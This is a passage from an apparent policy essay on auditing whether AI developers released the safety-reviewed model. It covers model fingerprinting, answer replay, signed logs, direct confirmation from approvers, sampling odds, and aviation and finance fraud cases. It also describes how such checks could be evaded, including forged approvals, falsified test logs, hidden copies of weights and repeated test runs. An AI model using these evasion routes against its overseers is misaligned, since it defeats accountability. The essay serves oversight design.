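All these comparisons need a trusted set of answers. An auditor checking a reseller of Claude can get them from Anthropic's own service, but no outside source can supply them for checking which checkpoint Anthropic reviewed. The auditor could instead collect these reference answers during the review. Miao and colleagues used 5,000 requests per model to collect theirs, which cost less than $1 for each of the four models they priced. After the release, the auditor would send the same questions to the public service from ordinary accounts.

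Some services also report the probability the model assigned to each token, which allows a more sensitive test. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and track the probabilities for the first token of the reply. This log probability method can detect a single step of further training, and checking every hour would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two providers declined to give details and two didn't reply, so most of the changes remain unconfirmed. The method can't distinguish new hardware from a new model, and only 23% of the services they could reach report probabilities.

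The follow-up method from 2026 needs only the reply. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token, because even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had replaced one Mistral model with another.

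### Replaying answers on the approved model

An auditor with access to the approved weights can run a much stronger test. Models generate text partly at random, and a starting number called a seed determines the random choices. If the developer records the seed, the auditor can run a customer's question and the released model's answer through the approved model and check whether it would have produced the same text with that seed.

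Requiring answers to match exactly would be too strict, because tiny rounding differences can change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same question over 1,000 runs, even with random sampling turned off. When they compared answers token by token, more than 98% of tokens matched. This comparison let them detect a heavily compressed model almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting smaller changes to the settings took up to a few thousand tokens, and the smallest change was hard to detect when the auditor used different chips from the provider.

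Replay can also expose a provider that substitutes another model only occasionally. Suppose 1% of answers come from an unreviewed model and the auditor replays 300 answers chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one answer from the unreviewed model is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. To reveal the substitution, that answer must be long enough to distinguish the two models.

The auditor has to choose the sample, since a developer could otherwise hand over only answers from the approved model. METR's arrangement with Anthropic excludes customer data, so METR would have to send its own questions from accounts that Anthropic couldn't recognise, then replay the answers.

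### Updates that break the match

A fingerprint changes completely whether an engineer fixes a typo in the system prompt or removes a safeguard. Developers make small changes all the time. Nebius, one of the providers that declined to explain a suspected change, said it makes changes regularly. If every change stops a release, staff will soon look for a way around the check.

A developer could decide in advance what each kind of change requires. Correcting a typo might need one signature, adding a filter might need a short set of tests, and retraining the weights might need a full review. Each change would get a log entry with the new fingerprint and a link to the version it came from. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a framework called AuditableLLM that logs every round of further training this way, though no common standard for such records exists yet.

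Many small changes can add up to a model that nobody has reviewed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions fails. An approval in the log could similarly expire after a set number of minor changes.

### False entries, weak tests and hidden copies

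An engineer can enter "passed" for a test she never ran, and her signature will still be valid and the chain intact. Song makes the same point about signed receipts, which are statements by the party under suspicion. The developer can reduce the risk by letting only the testing software enter results, and protected hardware can confirm that the software ran on the listed weights. The log also permanently records when the engineer made her claim, so she can't change it later to fit what investigators find.

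The software should log the pass mark and the start of each run before any result exists, to stop a company from repeating a test until the model passes, as some drug laboratories did with their samples. An auditor could then see any run that has no result and ask what happened to it.

A panel can also approve the right checkpoint on poor evidence, and every fingerprint will still match. The benchmarks in the Attestable Audits prototype covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations, so even a flawless record of those results would be very little evidence of whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

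Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to check. Outsiders can't send them questions, and attestation works only on machines where the company has switched it on. An engineer could copy the weights to an unlisted machine without creating a log entry. An auditor could look for such copies by comparing the total computing time on the company's chips with the time used by the logged models. A large unexplained difference would justify further questions, but the computing time for a single copy that served a few researchers would probably be hard to distinguish from that of the company's other experiments.

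## Which checks would catch which false claims

Hashes and protected hardware can establish which model a company ran, but most false claims about a safety review concern what people decided and when. Older and cheaper checks often work better for those. The table applies seven checks to the five kinds of false claim. "Yes" means that the check would normally expose the claim, assuming that the documents are genuine and the supposed approver answers honestly.

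| Check | No review took place | Review covered another version | Review came after release | Result or conditions misreported | Exemption invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the signed decision | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Ask the supposed approver directly | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Compare logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Inspect without notice | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
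| Repeat a test | No | Sometimes | No | Sometimes | No |
| Insider report | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Match hashes | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |

A signed decision can show that a developer released a different version from the one reviewed only if it identifies the exact checkpoint. A panel member who remembers approving "the new model" may not help either. Logs are better evidence of a switch, because the testing software can record which checkpoint it loaded and the servers can record which one they run. Logs also help check claims about timing, because they can show when outsiders first used the model, which the panel may never have known.

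Repeating a test reveals little about whether a model was reviewed, since an unreviewed model can still pass. It helps mainly when the company has misreported a score or the released model behaves differently from the one in the test report.

Comparing the released model's hash with the hashes of approved models exposes a missing review, because an unreviewed model has no approved hash to match. But an exempt model would have no approved hash either, so this check can't show whether a claimed exemption is real. If a review came a month late and the model hadn't changed, the hashes would still match, so the check wouldn't reveal the delay.

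A surprise inspection mostly makes the other checks harder to prepare for, since nobody has time to write the missing exemption. An insider could expose any of the five false claims, but only if they know about it and are willing to speak.

Asking the approver and comparing logs would together expose all five kinds of false claim, and both take little effort. The other checks matter most when one of the table's two assumptions is wrong.

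### The OpenAI cases

Helen Toner's request for documents showed that the claim about three approved enhancements was false. If Mira Murati's account is right, her conversation with Jason Kwon showed that the claimed legal exemption was false too. Neither check needed new technology, but both depended on someone deciding to make them, which is a good reason to make such checks routine.

The GPT-4 test in India was harder to catch because, according to published accounts, nobody had told the directors anything about it that they could check. Comparing a list of everywhere the model was running with a list of approvals would have shown that the test lacked approval. But Microsoft ran the test, so OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's records or a contract that required Microsoft to report each new use.

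### If someone had forged the documents

Toner's request would not have caught the false claim if someone had forged papers showing three approvals. To catch it, she would have had to take the papers to the people named on them.

Airlines rely on the same precaution for spare parts. Many new engine parts come with an authorised release certificate, on which an approved inspector certifies that the part matches its design. The certificate gives the maker's name and official approval number, a description of the part, a date, a unique tracking number, and the inspector's name and signature, according to an English judge's remarks when sentencing one forger (Picken, 2026, *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks*). The maker must keep a copy so that others can verify the certificate later.

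Jose Zamora ran AOG Technics, a British parts broker that sold 60,234 parts with false certificates between January 2019 and July 2023. An employee of the Portuguese airline TAP had emailed him about 140 apparently genuine certificates, and he altered some of the details. He later made his own certificates with a graphic designer's help. Picken called the forgeries almost indistinguishable from real certificates. Zamora also forged shipping papers to support them, so a customer who asked AOG for more documents might have received more forgeries.

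In June 2023 TAP's maintenance division, by then an AOG customer, gave the details of one certificate to the engine's manufacturers. They replied that the supposed signatory did not work for them. The part also looked older than its papers indicated, according to court documents quoted by Reuters journalists Hepher, Insinna and Shepardson. Regulators issued safety notices about six weeks after TAP's enquiry. Fifty customers had bought parts with false certificates, and any of them could have made the same enquiry earlier. Zamora received a prison sentence of four years and eight months, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*.

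The Microsoft members of the joint safety panel, who did not report to Sam Altman, would have been the best people for OpenAI's directors to ask.

### Asking the right person

A direct question fails as a check if the wrong person answers it. Peregrine Financial Group, an American futures broker, overstated its 2011 accounts by more than $215 million. Its auditor followed standard practice and wrote to the bank to confirm the balance, but she let Peregrine's staff prepare the form and identify the recipient. The form went to a post office box that Russell Wasendorf, the firm's owner, secretly controlled. He forged a bank employee's signature to confirm the false balance, according to the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2013).

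In a signed statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges*, Wasendorf wrote that his forgeries had begun nearly 20 years earlier. A source in Fox Business' *Wasendorf Forged Bank Docs for Years to Cover Up Missing Funds* said the scheme began to unravel when the National Futures Association, an industry regulator, pressed to confirm balances electronically and directly with the bank. His resistance made the association suspicious.

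The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of US listed companies, has rules against this trick. Its *AS 2310* requires the auditor to choose what to confirm, and to send the request and receive the reply directly. A reply from an unexpected address is a warning sign. An oral answer counts as no answer, so the auditor must find other evidence. The auditor must also consider whether the person replying has a reason to mislead.

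The PCAOB notes that a blank form may produce more reliable evidence than one that states the expected answer. A checker at OpenAI could have asked the panel "Which enhancements did you approve?" instead of "Did you approve these three?" A busy person can say yes to the second question without looking anything up. Blank forms take more effort to answer, so fewer people return them, but that is a small problem when the panel is perhaps a dozen colleagues.

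By these standards, Murati's conversation with Kwon would not have been enough until Kwon put his answer in writing. Even a written answer would have been weaker evidence than a letter from a bank, because Kwon worked for the company whose claim was in question.

### If the approver had been complicit

If Kwon had backed the claim of an exemption and, as general counsel, had the authority to grant one, the exemption might have been real. It would then matter when he granted it, since an approver can help a colleague by agreeing after the event. Only a record with a trustworthy date could show the timing, such as an entry in a log whose fingerprint an outsider already holds.

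If panel members falsely say that they met and approved a model, a checker could compare their story with the test logs, their calendars and the recollections of the engineers who would have prepared the papers. If the engineers were lying too, and someone had altered the logs before any fingerprint of them left the company, the truth would probably come out only if one of the people involved admitted it.

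### Checking four releases or all twelve

Suppose a developer makes 12 release decisions a year and lies about one. An auditor who picks four at random misses the false one with probability

(11/12) × (10/11) × (9/10) × (8/9) = 8/12

and so finds it one time in three. An auditor who checks all 12 is certain to find it if the check itself works.

Real checks sometimes fail. If an auditor examines *k* of *N* decisions, and the check recognises a false claim with probability *s*, the chance of exposing a single false claim is

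*P* = (*k*/*N*) × *s*

The success rates in the table, 80% for a fairly good check and 50% for a poor one, are assumptions. Nobody has measured the actual rates at AI developers.

| Decisions checked, out of 12 | Perfect check | Check that works 80% of the time | Check that works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | 13% |
| 4 | 33% | 27% | 17% |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | 50% |

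The first two rows reflect common practice in financial auditing. Wolters Kluwer's *Sampling theory* gives the traditional guidance for testing internal controls: two instances of a monthly control, eight of a weekly one and 30 of a daily one. The audit firm Linford & Co suggests three for a monthly control and treats any deviation as a failure. An auditor who sampled release approvals this way would miss a single false approval at least three times in four. That may be acceptable for a monthly bank reconciliation, where the auditor wants to know whether staff generally do the job and a single lapse rarely does much harm, but a single unreviewed model could do a great deal of harm.

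The PCAOB's *AS 2315* distinguishes sampling risk, which falls as the sample grows, from nonsampling risk, which includes an auditor examining a false record without recognising that it is false. Checking more releases does not reduce the second risk, but adding a different kind of check can. If two checks each catch a false claim 80% of the time and fail independently, the probability that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. But if one check relies on minutes and the other on logs, and one executive can fake both, the second check may add nothing.

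Sampling works better against a company that lies repeatedly. If the company lies about one of its 12 decisions each year, checking four at random each year with a perfect check has a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³) of finding at least one lie within three years. By then the company may have released three models on false claims. Checking all 12 decisions would take only eight more short checks a year, so there is little reason to accept that risk.

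Checking everything produces more false alarms. If careless paperwork causes a mismatch in 5% of honest releases, a developer with 12 honest releases in a year has a 46% chance of at least one mismatch. Auditors should therefore ask the developer to explain a first mismatch before accusing it of making a false claim.

### The thousands of records behind a decision

A release decision may rest on thousands of test results, log entries and changes to settings. Checking them all by hand could take weeks, so sampling makes sense.

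In its manual for auditing US government accounts, GAO (2026) advises auditors that a sample of 45 items with no deviations is enough for 90% confidence that the true deviation rate is no higher than 5%. If 5% of the records had deviations, a random sample of 45 would miss all of them with probability 0.95⁴⁵, or just under 10%. For 95% confidence, the sample rises to 58. These figures assume more than 5,000 items, but a smaller set doesn't reduce the sample much. With 300 records, the auditor would still need to check about 42 for 90% confidence.

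An auditor can find no false records in a sample and still miss an important one. In a release of 6,000 records, a single false record could be the score that kept the model below a danger threshold, and a random sample of 45 has less than a 1% chance of including it. The auditor should therefore check every result that could have changed the panel's decision and sample only the rest.

A developer shouldn't benefit from missing records. GAO tells auditors to count an item as a deviation if they can't examine it, for instance because the documents are missing, and can't use another procedure instead. Under the same rule, a developer that had lost the approval record for a released model would fail the check on that model.

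### A minimum procedure for one release

A developer could combine the aviation certificate with two ideas from financial auditing, direct confirmation and segregation of duties. Segregation means no single person controls every critical stage of a process, because someone who did could both cause an error and hide it. Wasendorf alone controlled Peregrine's customer account and financial reporting, which the CFTC called a material inadequacy in the firm's controls.

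The developer would open a numbered record for each release and complete it in five steps.

| Step | What goes into the record | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the model | Fingerprints of its files, and the reviews that the safety framework requires | Release manager |
| 2. Test it | Pass marks set in advance, every test run and every result | Testing software makes the entries, and the head of testing signs |
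| 3. Decide | Approval, rejection or exemption, with any conditions, the date and the time | Every panel member signs, and anyone who grants an exemption signs that separately |
| 4. Confirm | The approvers' own written accounts of what they decided | An internal auditor who reports to the board's safety committee |
| 5. Release | Fingerprints of the files on the servers, the settings that put the conditions into effect, and the time of first outside use | An engineer who took no part in steps 2 and 3 |

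In step 4, the auditor picks at least two panel members and finds their addresses in the staff directory, not in the release record. The auditor sends each of them a form with only the record number filled in, and asks what the panel decided, which version the decision covered and what conditions it set. If the record lists an exemption, the auditor writes to whoever supposedly granted it. The auditor then compares the replies with the signed decision and the test logs. An oral exemption has no effect until the person granting it has signed and dated it.

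"Release" has to include limited trials, use by a partner and extensive internal use. Otherwise someone could avoid the procedure by calling a launch a test.

The people who rely on the record don't all need the same information.

| Recipient | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Board safety committee | The full record, the written confirmations and any mismatch | Before release |
| Outside auditor | The same, plus the underlying logs and a list of every model in use, drawn from computing records | Soon after each release |
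| Regulator | The record number and the log's latest fingerprint, with the full record on request | Before release |
| Public | The dates of the decision and the release, and whether the approval had conditions or the model was exempt | At release |

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) weighs similar options for outside reviews of whether developers follow their frameworks. In the most comprehensive version, the public gets a summary and key stakeholders privately get the detailed results, but the review happens only once every 12 months. An annual review suits slow-moving matters such as staffing, but it could come almost a year after a false claim about a release, so the auditor should look at each release soon after it happens. Brundage and colleagues likewise want major changes, including new releases, to trigger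 a review.

Homewood and colleagues also suggest pairing a large accounting firm with a company that evaluates AI models, because the accountants know how to check compliance but have little experience with advanced AI.

No law appears to require that a regulator receive a fingerprint before each release, so that part would be voluntary for now. The six companies in the White House accord could include the rest in the minimum standards for technical controls they have promised to adopt.

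### What happens on a mismatch

After the AOG fraud, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics*, which asked airlines to contact the organisation named on each certificate. If that organisation said it had not issued the certificate, EASA recommended quarantining the part, or replacing it if it was already in an engine. EASA also asked airlines to report what they found.

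A developer can do much the same. If the mismatch concerns the version, the date, the decision, a condition or an exemption, the developer delays the release. It can correct a misspelled name later. If the model is already in use, the developer returns to the last approved version or limits access until it knows what happened. This is far easier than taking an engine apart, provided that the model runs on servers the developer or its partner controls. A developer can't recall weights that the public has downloaded, so it must complete every check before publishing them.

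The internal auditor should secure the records before asking anyone to explain the mismatch. When TAP questioned AOG's certificate for the parts, AOG's quality director, who was probably fictitious, replied that it was "imperative" to return them so that AOG could inspect them. TAP kept them in quarantine. An AI developer would make the mistake TAP avoided if it sent a doubtful approval back to the executive who supplied it and asked for a better copy.

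The auditor then questions the people who signed, one at a time, and gives them a chance to correct factual errors. The auditor, not the executive whose claim is in doubt, should tell the board's committee about the mismatch within a day. If the claim proves false, the company corrects it and rechecks that executive's other releases.

Sometimes the auditor will find that correcting the paperwork for a release isn't enough. Picken noted that without genuine certificates nobody could confirm that AOG's parts met the requirements, although Zamora said he had believed they were airworthy. Similarly, a model without a genuine review may be safe, but the company has to review it before saying so.

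### Cost, delay, box-ticking and thinner records

The procedure itself is cheap. If each release took 30 hours of extra staff time at $200 an hour, 12 releases would cost $72,000 a year. The outside auditor would cost more, and Homewood and colleagues point out that some costs of an outside review don't shrink with its scope, which makes these reviews harder for small companies to afford. They suggest that the company first do its own review and appoint one person to deal with the auditor.

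Delay may matter more to a company racing a competitor. The confirmations could take a day or two if panel members are slow to answer, but engineers can prepare the launch in the meantime. An urgent security fix shouldn't have to wait, so one authorised person could sign a temporary exemption that lapses after, say, three days unless the panel confirms it. The auditor should count these exemptions, because a company with an emergency every month is probably avoiding its own procedure.

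Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Once reviews are routine, panel members may sign a record without reading it, and the auditor would still find every signature in place. The blank form helps a little, because a member who hasn't read the papers will struggle to state the conditions. Vague commitments are a bigger problem. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews can become box-ticking exercises when almost any conduct would satisfy a framework's commitments. The developer can reduce this risk by stating exactly what triggers a review and who must approve the release, but the procedure can't force it to make demanding commitments.

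Staff may also write less down once they know auditors will read it. Homewood and colleagues give several reasons employees hold back from reviewers, including fear of retaliation, shared financial rewards and worry about lawsuits. A note that a model might be dangerous could later help someone prove the company was negligent. Private interviews and protection for people who speak up would help, but lawyers will still tell engineers to be careful about what they put in an email.

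The release record should therefore contain only the version, results, decision, conditions, dates and names, not the argument that led to the decision. Panel members could still debate freely and keep separate notes. If they stopped keeping notes, an outsider would find it harder to judge whether they had reviewed the model well, but could still establish that they had approved it, and when.
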